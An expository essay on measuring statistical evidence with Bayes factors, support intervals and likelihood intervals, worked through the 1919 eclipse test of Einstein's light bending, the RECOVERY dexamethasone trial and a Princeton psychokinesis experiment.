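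If the 4-inch lens had given 3.5 with the same standard error, the data would still have favoured 1.75 over 0.87 by more than 10²⁵ to 1, but there would also have been about 72 bits against 1.75. It would then have been sensible to conclude that the correct value was missing from the list or that the measurement had gone wrong. The actual result gave only 2.3 bits against 1.75, which was no reason to suspect either problem. A good fit does not rule out either problem, though, because both could have produced much the same estimate.

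### The photographs that gave 0.93

The main dispute about the background assumptions concerns the astrographic telescope at Sobral. Earman and Glymour (1980), in *Relativity and Eclipses*, wrote that the British results conflicted and could confirm Einstein's theory only if one ignored many of the measurements. They also accused Eddington of bias in suppressing the unfavourable Sobral result and promoting his own poorer photographs. Popular books repeated the charge, and some readers concluded that Eddington had faked the result.

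A telescope fault can imitate the bending of light. Kennefick explains that the main danger is a change of scale, meaning that the eclipse photograph is slightly more magnified than the night-time one. Gravity and extra magnification both shift the stars' images outwards from the Sun, which is at the centre of the photograph, but gravity shifts the images closest to the Sun most, while magnification shifts the furthest ones most. With sharp images of enough stars, an astronomer can separate the two effects.

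The 4-inch photographs passed this test. After Dyson and colleagues allowed for changes of scale, the star nearest the Sun was 1.02 arcseconds out of place, where Einstein's theory predicted 0.88. The furthest star was 0.20 out of place, where the theory predicted 0.32. A leftover change of scale would have shifted the furthest star more than the nearest.

The astrographic images were so blurred that the Greenwich team measured them in only one direction. Those measurements pinned down little more than a combination of the two effects:

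deflection + 0.243 × change of scale = 0.0435,

in turns of the measuring screw. Dyson and colleagues estimated the change of scale from the same blurred photographs as 0.082. This leaves 0.024 for the deflection, or 0.93 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. But they could not tell whether the Sun's heat, which had distorted the telescope's mirror, had really changed the magnification or had only blurred the images. If it had only blurred them, the change of scale would be 0.020, the amount that the atmosphere and the Earth's motion produce. The deflection would then be 0.039, or 1.52 arcseconds. So the same photographs give a value near Newton's or one near Einstein's, depending on an assumption that nobody could check at the time.

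Eddington's result also depended on an assumption about scale. His eclipse photographs showed too few stars to estimate the scale, so he took it from photographs of another part of the sky, comparing five pairs from Oxford and Principe. He argued that this was safe because the temperature on the island hardly varied. If he had used the most extreme of the five comparisons instead of their average, his estimate would have fallen from 1.61 to 1.09. With the same standard error, the Principe data would then have favoured Newton's value by 2.6 to 1.

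### Did it matter that Dyson left them out?

Dyson and colleagues gave no error for the astrographic result. Earman and Glymour gave it an error of 0.48 and argued that the astrographic photographs deserved about the same weight as those from Principe. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody object that 0.48 is the scatter among the photographs, which does not reveal a fault that shifts all of them together. They substitute 0.9, but this is also a measure of scatter, taken from their own fit. They describe their combined results as only indicative.

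The choice between Newton and Einstein depends little on which of these errors one uses. With the estimate of 0.95 that Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody obtain from the published measurements, and Earman and Glymour's error of 0.48, the astrographic photographs favour Newton's 0.87 over Einstein's 1.75 by about 4 to 1. This roughly cancels the 3.7 to 1 for Einstein from Principe, leaving the 80 million to 1 for Einstein from the 4-inch lens. Earman and Glymour expected an average of all three telescopes' results to fall between the two predictions, but Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody calculate 1.82, slightly above Einstein's.

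A much smaller error would have put the two telescopes' results in real conflict. In October 1919, Eddington told Dyson that he thought the probable errors of both Sobral results were below 0.1. A probable error of 0.1 is a standard error of 0.15. With that error and the published estimate of 0.93, the astrographic photographs would supply 25 bits against 1.75 and favour 0.87 over 1.75 by about 4 million to 1. Each telescope's data would then refute the value supported by the other telescope's data. Some assumption about at least one of the telescopes would have to be false, but we could not tell which from the bits alone.

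In the early hours of 30 May, Davidson and Crommelin developed four of the astrographic photographs and found that the focus had changed badly. Their note from that night, which Dyson and colleagues print in full, ends with "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." By July, the telescope was back in focus although nobody had adjusted it. The 4-inch lens showed no such change. These observations are a good reason to blame the astrographic telescope for the conflict, whichever theory its result favoured.

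### The charge of bias

In an earlier essay, *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), Kennefick uses the expedition's papers to argue that Eddington did not make the decision to reject the astrographic result. The Greenwich team analysed the Sobral photographs without him, and the note rejecting that result appears to be in Dyson's handwriting. Dyson was sceptical of relativity and later wrote that the expedition's result was "contrary to my expectations". According to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019), Dyson relied partly on Davidson, who had operated the telescope and judged it untrustworthy before the analysis began.

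Dyson's first draft averaged the two Sobral results, which gave 1.83, closer to Einstein's prediction than the 4-inch result alone. Eddington objected, "particularly because it makes the mean come so near the truth". He was evidently sure that Einstein was right, but he argued against a calculation that would have improved the agreement with Einstein's theory, which one would not expect from someone fixing the result.

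This is a strong defence of Eddington against the charge of discarding the Sobral data, but a weaker one of the decision itself, because the Greenwich team analysed the astrographic photographs first and knew the results from both telescopes when they chose between them. Knowing the results could have influenced them even if they had no wish to help Einstein. The note of 30 May is better evidence that the decision was sound, because it was written before anyone had measured a deflection on the Sobral photographs.

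*Not Only Because of Theory* describes the astronomer Geoffrey Harvey's 1979 reanalysis of the surviving Sobral photographs. His colleagues at the Greenwich observatory had remeasured the photographs with a modern machine, this time in both directions, which made it much easier to separate the deflection from the change of scale. The results, with standard errors, were 1.90 ± 0.11 for the 4-inch lens and 1.55 ± 0.34 for the astrographic telescope.

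| Estimate from the astrographic photographs | Bits against 0.87 | Bits against 1.75 | The data favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, with Earman and Glymour's error of 0.48 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.87, by 4.0 to 1 |
| 1.55 ± 0.34, as remeasured | 4.5 | 0.8 | 1.75, by 6.2 to 1 |

The photographs that had seemed to support Newton now weakly support Einstein. The new estimate is very close to the 1.52 that Dyson and colleagues obtained by assuming the heat had not changed the magnification. The 1919 estimate of the scale was therefore probably wrong, and Dyson was right not to trust a result that depended on it.

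### Rivals missing from the list

The other premise, that the list of rivals is complete, is harder to defend. Dyson and colleagues introduced their three values with the words "Apart from possible surprises". Earman and Glymour called the choice a "false trichotomy". Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reply that no other value had a strong theoretical justification at the time, and that scientists routinely test a new result against the theories available. That justifies testing the three values, but it does not show that one of them had to be correct, since physicists might not yet have thought of the right theory.

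One known rival explanation was that gas around the Sun bent the starlight, as the Earth's atmosphere does. A suitable choice of density could explain almost any shift, and a density that gave 1.98 would fit the 4-inch estimate 2.3 times as well as Einstein's value does. Measuring the size of the shift more precisely therefore could not have eliminated this explanation. Dyson and colleagues rejected it using knowledge about the Sun rather than the eclipse data. They calculated that, at a height of one solar radius above the surface, the gas would have to refract light about as strongly as air at 1/140 of atmospheric pressure, and they considered such a density out of the question.

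Even a correct value does not establish the theory that predicted it, because another theory may predict the same value or one very close to it. Dyson and colleagues noted that astronomers had not yet found the slight reddening of sunlight that Einstein also predicted. They therefore claimed support for his law of gravitation, which gave the right values for the bending of light and the orbit of Mercury, but left open whether other parts of his theory needed changing.

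In 1961, the physicists Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a theory of gravity that could come much closer to Einstein's prediction than Newton's did. It has an adjustable constant, ω, and predicts

deflection = 1.75 × (3 + 2ω)/(4 + 2ω).

If ω is 6, Brans and Dicke's theory predicts a deflection of 1.64. The 4-inch data give 4.1 bits against this value, which is just inside their 95% interval, and the Principe data give almost none. Together, the data from the two telescopes favour 1.64 over Newton's 0.87 by about 120 million to 1. The refutation of 0.87 therefore supports Brans and Dicke's value almost as strongly as it supports Einstein's. The data favour Einstein's value over theirs by only 2.5 to 1.

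Suppose someone in 1919 had given equal probabilities to 0, 0.87 and 1.75. After seeing the results from the 4-inch lens and Principe, they would have been practically certain of 1.75. If they had also included 1.64, with the same probability as the others, they would have ended with 71% for 1.75 and 29% for 1.64. The bits against 0.87 are the same in both cases.

Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody point out that the expeditions set out only to choose between Newton and Einstein, not to test how accurate Einstein's prediction is. The 4-inch photographs were good enough for that choice, provided that no large fault had escaped notice. Testing the prediction's accuracy takes far more precise measurements, and even those cannot eliminate every rival, because larger values of ω bring Brans and Dicke's prediction as close to 1.75 as one likes. If ω is 50, their prediction is 1.73, and the 1919 data favour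 1.75 over it by only 1.1 to 1.

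## Dexamethasone for Covid-19: computing an interval of supported values

The eclipse astronomers compared values that theories had predicted exactly. Doctors testing a drug rarely have such a theory, so to find out which sizes of benefit their data support, they must compare each candidate value with an alternative spread over many values. Pawel and colleagues show how to do this with only an estimate and its standard error, which readers can get from most medical articles. Their example is a British trial of the steroid dexamethasone in patients hospitalised with Covid-19.

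In the RECOVERY trial, doctors randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) reported that 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual-care group died within 28 days. After adjustment for age, the hazard ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.93, so patients on dexamethasone died at a rate about 17% lower than those on usual care.

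The natural logarithm of the hazard ratio is −0.19, and its interval runs from −0.29 to −0.07. Pawel and colleagues round the standard error to 0.05, but the width of the interval implies 0.055. A hazard ratio of 1 (no effect) is 3.4 standard errors from the estimate, which gives 10.5 bits of information against it. Those bits don't show which effects the data support.

### From a Bayes factor to an interval

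The *k* support interval contains the parameter values under which the observed data are at least *k* times as likely as under a stated alternative. For RECOVERY, the alternative is that the log hazard ratio has a normal distribution with mean −0.22 and standard deviation 2. The mean is the logarithm of 0.8, which corresponds to the 20% reduction in deaths that the trial's sample size was meant to detect. The steering committee had chosen that sample size without having seen any results. The standard deviation is roughly the standard error of a log hazard ratio estimated from a single death. Statisticians call such a distribution a unit-information prior because it contains about as much information as one observation.

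Write *x* for the estimate, σ for its standard error, θ for the tested value, and *m* and τ for the mean and standard deviation of the prior. If θ is correct, estimates scatter around θ with variance σ². The likelihood of θ is the height of that bell curve at *x*, which is proportional to

(1/σ) × exp(−(*x* − θ)²/2σ²).

Under the alternative, the estimate varies for two reasons. The true value varies around *m* with variance τ², and the estimate varies around the true value with variance σ². The two variances add, so the alternative's average likelihood is the height at *x* of a bell curve centred on *m* with variance σ² + τ². Dividing the first height by the second gives the Bayes factor for θ over the alternative:

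√(1 + τ²/σ²) × exp(½[(*x* − *m*)²/(σ² + τ²) − (*x* − θ)²/σ²]).

The limits of the interval are the two values of θ at which this equals *k*. Taking logarithms and solving for θ gives

*x* ± σ × √(ln(1 + τ²/σ²) + (*x* − *m*)²/(σ² + τ²) − 2 ln *k*).

In RECOVERY, the first term under the root is 7.19. The second is almost 0 because the estimate is close to the centre of the prior. For *k* = 10, the third term is 4.61, which leaves 2.59. The square root of that is 1.61, so the interval extends 1.61 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For *k* = 1/10, the logarithm of *k* is negative, so the 4.61 is added instead, and the interval extends 3.43 standard errors on either side.

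| *k* | Log hazard ratio | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.27 to −0.10 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| 1 | −0.33 to −0.04 | 0.72 to 0.96 |
| 1/10 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 0.69 to 1.00 |

The intervals for *k* = 10 and *k* = 1/10 match those that Pawel and colleagues published. Starting from the rounded standard error of 0.05 gives −0.36 to −0.02 for *k* = 1/10, which wrongly excludes a hazard ratio of 1.

### What it means for a value to be inside

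Every hazard ratio from 0.76 to 0.91 predicted the data at least ten times as well as the alternative did. This comparison applies to each value separately, so it does not mean that the odds are 10 to 1 that the true ratio lies in this range. *The Support Interval* (Wagenmakers, Gronau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced support intervals, gives an example with 8 successes in 10 attempts. With the paper's prior, the *k* = 3 interval for the success rate runs from 0.75 to 0.84, and the probability that the true rate lies inside it is only 27%.

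We can conclude much less about the values in the *k* = 1/10 interval. It includes every value under which the data were at least one tenth as likely as under the alternative. A hazard ratio of 1 is just inside, although the data were 8.7 times as likely under the alternative. Pawel and colleagues accordingly describe the values in this interval as "at least not strongly contradicted". Only an interval with *k* above 1 consists entirely of values that the data support.

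At *k* = 1, the data are exactly as probable under each limit as under the alternative. Starting from the alternative's prior, the data raise the probability of values inside this interval and lower the probability of values outside it. Wagenmakers and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that data support a hypothesis when they raise its probability, and before him to John Maynard Keynes.

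Being outside an interval with *k* above 1 does not refute a value, either. Among the 1,535 RECOVERY patients who were not receiving oxygen, the hazard ratio was 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.55. With the same alternative as before, the *k* = 10 support interval runs from 1.05 to 1.35. The data favour a ratio of 1 over the alternative by 6.5 to 1, and the support interval excludes it only because inclusion requires at least 10 to 1. There are only 2.4 bits against a ratio of 1. Someone who read the support interval as a confidence interval would mistakenly take the exclusion of 1 as evidence that dexamethasone harms these patients.

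### How the alternative changes the answer

The alternative in this example is extremely broad, with 95% of its weight on hazard ratios between 0.016 and 40. It allows for a steroid that cuts the death rate by 98% or multiplies it by 40. Most of these hazard ratios predicted the data very poorly, so a single value can easily predict the data better than their average. Reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 0.2 would put 95% of the weight between 0.54 and 1.18, which is much closer to what a doctor might have expected. A researcher could also use the planned ratio of 0.8 as the only alternative.

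| Alternative (standard deviation on the log scale) | Best-fitting value over the alternative | *k* = 1 support interval | *k* = 10 support interval | Alternative over a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0.8, standard deviation 2 | 36 | 0.72 to 0.96 | 0.76 to 0.91 | 8.7 |
| Centred on 0.8, standard deviation 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.76 to 0.91 | empty | 83 |
| Exactly 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.80 to 0.86 | empty | 254 |

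The values from 0.76 to 0.91 are those with strong support compared with the broad alternative, but they are also the only values with any support compared with the narrower one. The data and the P-values are the same in both cases, but the narrower alternative predicted the data better. Each ratio therefore has less support when compared with it, and the evidence against a ratio of 1 is stronger.

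For some values, changing the alternative reverses the conclusion. The data favour a ratio of 0.93, the upper limit of the 95% interval, over the broad alternative by 4.3 to 1, but they favour the narrower alternative over 0.93 by 2.2 to 1. According to a theorem in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025), such reversals are always possible for a value more than one standard error from the estimate. If the alternative is a normal distribution centred on that value, the data favour the alternative when it is narrower than a single threshold width and the tested value when it is wider.

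This problem for Bayes factors is limited, because the required width may be absurd. For the RECOVERY data to favour a ratio of 1, the alternative would need a standard deviation of about 17.5 on the log scale, which would make a 40-million-fold change in the death rate unremarkable. The data therefore count against no effect under any sensible choice of width, though how strongly depends on the width. The conclusion about 0.93 is less secure, because two alternatives that researchers might really use give opposite results.

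The support interval also depends on where the alternative is centred. Pawel (2025), in *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, analyses baricitinib, another drug from the RECOVERY programme. The estimated log hazard ratio was −0.14, or 13% lower mortality, with a standard error of 0.064. Eight earlier trials had together suggested a reduction of about 43%. When Pawel uses the result of those trials as the alternative, the *k* = 1 support interval runs from a hazard ratio of 0.70 to 1.08, which includes no effect and slight harm. When he centres an equally wide alternative on the new estimate, the interval narrows to 0.80 to 0.94.

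The P-value for no effect of baricitinib is about 0.03, yet the data support no effect over the earlier trials' prediction by more than 20 to 1. This is good evidence that those trials exaggerated the benefit. But a 13% reduction predicted the data about 11 times as well as no effect did, so the result isn't evidence that the drug is useless.

Pawel and colleagues recommend a normal prior based on outside knowledge where there is any. Otherwise they suggest a unit-information prior centred on each tested value in turn, which gives almost the same intervals for dexamethasone. They also try a prior that gives no weight to the tested value and very little to values close to it, with 90% of its weight on death rates between half and double the tested one. With this prior, the evidence against a hazard ratio of 1 is much stronger, at 22 to 1. Hazard ratios very close to 1 predict nearly the same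 data as 1 does, so an alternative that gives little weight to them is easier to distinguish from 1. Because no single choice of prior is correct, they advise researchers to show the results for several plausible ones.

### When no value has enough support

A confidence interval for a normal estimate always contains something. A support interval with *k* above 1 can be empty, because the number under the square root can be negative. Suppose that the alternative is a unit-information prior centred on the estimate, and that the study has *n* observations. The prior variance is then *n* times σ², and the formula becomes

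*x* ± σ × √(ln(1 + *n*) − 2 ln *k*).

The root exists only if 1 + *n* is at least *k*², so the study needs at least *k*² − 1 observations, which is 8 for *k* = 3 and 99 for *k* = 10. With fewer than 99, even the best-fitting value has less than 10 to 1 support over this alternative. An empty interval therefore means that the data are too weak to give any value that much support, not that they refute every value. RECOVERY's standard error is equivalent to about 1,328 observations, so the most support any value could have is √1329, or about 36 to 1.

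This also makes the width of a support interval a poor guide to precision. For a log hazard ratio and *k* = 10, the interval first appears at 99 observations, as a single point. It widens with more data, reaches a maximum width of about 0.24 at around 270 observations, and then narrows again. Pawel and colleagues calculate that either 143 or 862 observations would give an interval 0.2 wide. The smaller study's interval would be that narrow only because very few values reach the required level of support. Its standard error would be almost two and a half times that of the larger study.

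### Comparing every value with the best-fitting one

Likelihood intervals avoid the choice of a prior by comparing each value with the one that fits the data best. A value belongs to the interval if its likelihood is at least *k* times the highest likelihood, where *k* is now at most 1. As Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, recounts, Fisher used levels of 1/2, 1/5 and 1/15, and described values outside the last of these as "obviously open to grave suspicion". For normal errors, the interval is

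*x* ± σ × √(−2 ln *k*).

Setting the square root to 1.96, as in a 95% confidence interval, gives *k* = exp(−1.96²/2), or 1/6.8. The 95% interval is therefore also a likelihood interval, and no rival value predicted the data more than 6.8 times as well as any value inside it. The same limit applies to a rival hypothesis that covers many values, because its likelihood is an average of theirs and can't exceed the highest of them.

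Royall usually used levels of 1/8 and 1/32, which for dexamethasone give intervals for the hazard ratio of 0.74 to 0.93 and 0.72 to 0.96. Pawel and colleagues quote his claim that such intervals "truly represent what confidence intervals are often mistaken to represent", namely the values that are "consistent with the observations". Royall denied that there can be evidence about a single hypothesis without an alternative, but he justified calling a single value consistent with the observations because the statement is true for every alternative. For any value in the 1/8 interval, no alternative is better supported by a factor of more than 8, so there is no need to specify one.

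This gives the word "compatible" a clear meaning in terms of likelihood, and it's a good answer to the worry that a confidence interval describes only a long-run procedure. But "every alternative" covers only other values of the parameter under the same background assumptions. A rival explanation involving a fault in the trial could still have a likelihood much more than 8 times that of a value inside the interval.

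Bayesians object to treating the best-fitting value as a serious alternative, because nobody could have specified it before seeing the data. Pawel and colleagues accept the likelihood interval as a useful bound but call it the "most blatantly biased assessment of support" and repeat an older description of it as cheating. In every study, the best-fitting value fits the data at least as well as the tested value, even when the tested value is correct. When the tested value is correct, the average of the best-fitting value's likelihood ratio over repeated studies is infinite, so the ratio is not an e-value.

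In RECOVERY, choosing the rival value after seeing the data makes little difference. The data support the best-fitting ratio of 0.83 over a ratio of 1 by about 320 to 1, and they support the planned ratio of 0.8, which the committee chose without knowing the results, over 1 by 254 to 1. The choice matters more near the edge of an interval. To measure how much, Pawel and colleagues restrict the rivals to a class of prior distributions, such as normal distributions centred on the tested value, and for each tested value pick the prior in that class that is least favourable to it. The resulting ranges are called minimum support intervals.

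| Confidence level | Most that any rival can beat a value at the edge by | Most that a normal prior centred on that value can beat it by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 28 | 6.5 |

A value at the edge of a 95% interval may therefore have only 2.1 to 1 against it, even when the analyst chooses the width of the prior to make the evidence against it as strong as possible. The Bayesian objection is right that 6.8 to 1 overstates the evidence against such a value. But Royall claims only that no rival does better than the bound, and using an unfairly strong rival to check this makes the claim safer.

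None of these bounds can show that the data support a value by more than 1 to 1. If the alternatives include the best-fitting value, the bound is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the tested value is itself the best-fitting one. If the alternatives are normal distributions centred on the tested value, some are so narrow that they predict practically the same data as the value itself. A value within one standard error of the estimate predicts the observed data better than every one of these distributions, but its advantage over the narrowest ones is arbitrarily small. A bound for a whole class of alternatives must hold even for those that predict the data best, so showing support above 1 requires choosing a particular alternative. Pawel and colleagues compare minimum support intervals to compatibility intervals in this respect, since both limit how much evidence there is against a value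 and neither can provide evidence for it.

Likelihood and confidence intervals also match only when there is one unknown parameter. Bickel notes that in general a likelihood set may contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. For ten normal means estimated together, the set at Royall's level of 1/8 contains the true combination in only about 6% of studies. With ten numbers to adjust, the best-fitting combination follows the chance errors so closely that its likelihood is usually more than 8 times that of the true combination.

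### Coverage without a fixed stopping point

If the alternative is fixed before the data arrive, a support interval with *k* below 1 has coverage of at least 1 − *k*. This is because the alternative's likelihood ratio over the true value is an e-value, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A support interval with *k* = 1/20 excludes only values for which this ratio is more than 20, so it contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

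The guarantee holds even if researchers recalculate the interval after every patient and stop whenever they like. Lindon and Malek proved this in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020). If researchers instead calculate ordinary confidence intervals repeatedly as the data accumulate and retain only the values inside every one, eventually no values will remain.

With the broad alternative, the *k* = 1/20 interval for dexamethasone runs from 0.68 to 1.01. It is almost twice as wide on the log scale as the ordinary 95% interval, and it includes 1, the value for no effect. With the narrower alternative, the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.98. Both have at least 95% coverage, so a poor choice of prior makes the interval less useful but not invalid. Protection against stopping based on the results was not necessary for RECOVERY's decision to stop recruiting to the dexamethasone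 group, because the steering committee made that decision when enrolment passed 2,000, without knowing the results.

The guarantee requires the data model to be correct, and it does not extend to likelihood intervals or other minimum support intervals, whose rivals depend on the data. It is also uninformative for intervals with *k* of 1 or more, since an interval that can be empty can't be guaranteed to contain the true value.

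### The support curve

Pawel and colleagues hesitate to recommend a standard value of *k*, since any cutoff would be as arbitrary as 95%. They consider 1 the least arbitrary, because the data favour a value only when its Bayes factor exceeds 1, but they would rather plot the Bayes factor for every value. Pawel's later paper calls this plot the support curve. It is the counterpart of the P-value function, and the *k* support interval contains the values where the curve is at or above *k*. The curve peaks at the value with the most support, and the height of the peak shows how much support that value has. This height depends on both the data and the alternative, whereas a P-value function always peaks at 1, however uninformative the data are.

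Pawel draws the curve for a large study of same-side bias in coin tossing. In 350,757 tosses by 48 people, the coin landed with the same side up as it started 178,079 times, or 50.8%. A physical theory had predicted about 51%, so the alternative was a narrow distribution around that figure. The data favour this alternative over 50% by more than 10¹⁷ to 1. Yet the *k* = 1 support interval runs from 50.6% to 50.9% and so excludes the predicted 51%, a mismatch that the first result alone would not have shown.

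The theory appeared to fail because the calculation assumed that all the tosses had the same probability. Some people showed a larger bias than others, and when Pawel allows for these differences, the average bias with the most support is 51%, as predicted. The support curve is as vulnerable to a wrong assumption as the P-value function is.

The choice of alternative is easiest to defend when it comes from an earlier claim that a new study is meant to check. In a well-known psychology experiment, people rated cartoons as funnier when they were made to smile, by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale (95% interval −0.05 to 1.69). Researchers repeated the experiment at 17 sites and found a combined difference of only 0.03 points (−0.11 to 0.16). Using the original result and its uncertainty as the alternative, Pawel finds that the new data favour a difference of exactly 0 by 29 to 1. The statin researchers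 could not claim such support for "no association", because their data did not favour it over the effect reported in earlier studies. The new cartoon data, however, also support many small differences over the original claim, since the *k* = 1 support interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21. They favour 0 over a difference of 0.1 points by only about 1.5 to 1.

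## A psychokinesis experiment: a value outside the interval that the data favour

Data can favour a value well outside their 95% confidence interval if the alternative is broad enough. A standard example comes from a laboratory at Princeton University that tested psychokinesis, the supposed power to influence machines by thought alone. Jahn, Dunne and Nelson (1987), in *Engineering Anomalies Research*, describe a machine that turned electronic noise into a random stream of positive and negative pulses. For every 200 pulses, it counted how many matched a regular alternation of plus and minus. A volunteer sat a few feet away, recorded whether they intended to raise or lower the count, and then tried to do so.

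A pulse counted as a success if it went the intended way. If thoughts make no difference, the success rate is one half. Over about seven years, 33 volunteers produced 104,490,000 pulses, of which 52,263,471 were successes. That is 18,471 more than half, or about one extra success per 5,700 pulses.

The estimated success rate is 0.500177. Its standard error, 0.5/√*n* for *n* pulses, is 0.000049. The 95% interval runs from 0.50008 to 0.50027. One half is 3.61 standard errors from the estimate, so its P-value is 0.0003, which is 11.7 bits of information against it.

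The astronomer William Jefferys (not Harold Jeffreys) argued in *Bayesian Analysis of Random Event Generator Data* (1990) that P-values can grossly exaggerate the evidence in experiments like these. York Dobyns, a member of the Princeton laboratory, replied in *On the Bayesian Analysis of REG Data* (1992). He calculated that the data favour a success rate of one half by 12 to 1 over the alternative that Jefferys had used at one point, a rate spread evenly from 0 to 1. But he also showed that other alternatives reverse the result.

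### One count, several alternatives

These ratios compare how probable the exact number of successes is under each hypothesis. If the rate could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal weight, every count from 0 to 104,490,000 is equally probable, so the observed count has a probability of about 1 in 104 million. If the rate is one half, that probability is 1 in 8.8 million, which is 12 times as high.

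| Hypothesis about the success rate | Chance of exactly 52,263,471 successes | Compared with one half, the data favour |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one half | 1 in 8.8 million | – |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 in 104 million | one half, by 12 to 1 |
| Spread evenly from 0.499 to 0.501 | 1 in 209,000 | the alternative, by 42 to 1 |
| Exactly 0.500177 (the estimate) | 1 in 12,800 | the alternative, by 686 to 1 |

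All three ratios are compatible with the P-value of 0.0003, which does not depend on the alternative. The ratios differ because the alternatives give different weight to rates that fit the data badly. Only rates between 0.5 and about 0.50035 make the observed count more probable than a rate of one half does, and they cover less than a two-thousandth of the range from 0 to 1. Nearly all the other rates make the count practically impossible. Restricting the alternative to rates within 0.001 of one half removes 99.8% of the range but almost none of the rates that fit. The alternative's average likelihood therefore rises 500-fold, and the ratio changes from 12 to 1 in favour of one half to 42 to 1 against it.

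A Bayesian credible interval can also exclude one half, so the conflict is not simply between Bayesians and their opponents. Suppose someone gives one half a prior probability of 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly from 0 to 1. After the experiment, one half has a probability of 92%. The remaining 8% is spread over other rates, and 95% of that 8% lies between 0.50008 and 0.50027. A credible interval based only on that 8% is the same as the confidence interval and excludes one half, the most probable value.

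Wagenmakers and colleagues find a milder form of the same conflict with 60 successes in 100 attempts. They propose the support interval as a remedy. For the Princeton data and the even spread from 0 to 1, the *k* = 1 support interval runs from 0.49997 to 0.50038, which includes one half.

### How the conflict grows with sample size

Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Jeffreys had described the mathematics in the 1930s, but he played down the disagreement with P-values. Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, showed how large it could become. One of his examples was a test of telepathy in which a guesser has a one-in-five chance of success on each card. Suppose that 1,600 guesses give a P-value of exactly 0.05. Someone who began with an even chance that there is no telepathy should, by Lindley's formula, raise it to 85%. (Lindley's text has 95%, but his own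 table agrees with the lower figure.)

An approximation by Jeffreys shows how the conflict depends on the number of observations, *n*. For a unit-information prior, the Bayes factor in favour of the tested value is roughly

√*n* × exp(−*z*²/2).

The first factor, √*n*, appears because a larger study has a smaller standard error, so a smaller share of the alternative's values comes close to the estimate. The second factor, exp(−*z*²/2), is the likelihood of the tested value relative to the best-fitting one, and it depends only on the P-value. For P-values up to 0.10, it is close to 3*p*. Wagenmakers used this to simplify the approximation to 3*p*√*n*, as he explains in *From p-values to Bayes Factors with 3p√n*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles.

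| Observations | Success rate that gives *p* = 0.05 | Bits against one half | Best-fitting rate over one half | One half over the broad alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.598 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5098 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50098 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 150 |

A P-value of 0.05 is evidence against one half when there are fewer than 44 observations, leaves the odds unchanged at 44, and is evidence for one half when there are more. For the Princeton data, the rule gives a Bayes factor of 9 in favour of one half, while Jeffreys's original formula gives 15. They differ because 3*p* approximates exp(−*z*²/2) poorly when the P-value is this small.

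In the table, the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting rate stays at 6.8 while the Bayes factor grows without limit. Cousins (2013) points out this difference in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*. The paradox therefore arises because the Bayes factor averages the likelihood over the alternative instead of taking its highest value.

Aust and colleagues tested Jeffreys's approximation on 704 published t-tests by comparing it with a standard Bayes factor for such tests. Jeffreys thought an error of up to a factor of 3 would seldom matter. The approximation was off by more than that only in very small samples, where it tended to understate strong evidence against the tested value. It was also close in 39 published comparisons of two proportions. These results are good evidence that a reader can recover the standard Bayes factor from a P-value and a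 sample size. They do not show that the broad prior behind that Bayes factor suits any particular question, and Aust and colleagues recommend narrower priors when there is strong background knowledge.

Whether a given P-value is evidence for or against the tested value also depends on the sample size. When the P-value is 0.01, the data favour the alternative by about 3.6 to 1 with 50 observations, but favour the tested value by about the same ratio with 10,000.

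Outright reversals seem to be uncommon in practice. *From P-values to Bayes Factors with eJAB*, another Bayesian Spectacles post, reports that Velidi and colleagues applied a generalised version of the approximation to 71,126 clinical trial findings and identified 487 instances of the paradox, less than 1%. The paradox requires the P-value to stay the same as the sample grows, but when there is a real effect of fixed size, the P-value tends to shrink. If the true success rate were 0.5002, a billion pulses would typically put the estimate more than 12 standard errors from one half. Both the P-value and the Bayes factor would then count overwhelmingly against one half, even with the broadest alternative.

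### Is the wide alternative a straw man?

Dobyns's main reply is that nobody who takes psychokinesis seriously thinks the success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A volunteer with a rate of 90% would score about 180 out of 200 in a trial lasting a fifth of a second, so the effect would be obvious without seven years of data. Dobyns observes that people would not be arguing about the effects if they were large.

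For this experiment he is right. The 12 to 1 is mostly evidence against large effects, which were not in dispute. If the alternative spreads its probability evenly within 0.042 of one half, the data are neutral, and with any narrower even spread they favour the alternative. How strongly they favour it depends heavily on the width. Among even spreads above one half, the data most favour the one from 0.5 to 0.50024, by 316 to 1 according to Dobyns's calculation, but nobody could have chosen that upper limit without seeing the result.

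He also shows that "spread evenly" can mean different things. Of the volunteers' 87 series, 56 came out in the intended direction. He treats each series as a single toss and compares a rate of one half with a rate spread evenly from 0 to 1. The data then favour the evenly spread rate by 5 to 1, although this version discards most of the information that had favoured one half by 12 to 1.

Dobyns had in effect replaced a very broad alternative with a narrow one. That explains the reversal more simply than Dobyns's own reading, in which it counts against the test and in favour of a real effect. A series contained about 1.2 million pulses, so a tiny shift in the pulse rate greatly changes the chance that a series succeeds. A pulse rate of 0.50075 would make about 95% of series successful. An even spread over the series success rate therefore puts 90% of the weight on pulse rates within 0.00075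 of one half. Because a spread that is even on one scale can be highly concentrated on another, it can't serve as a neutral description of ignorance.

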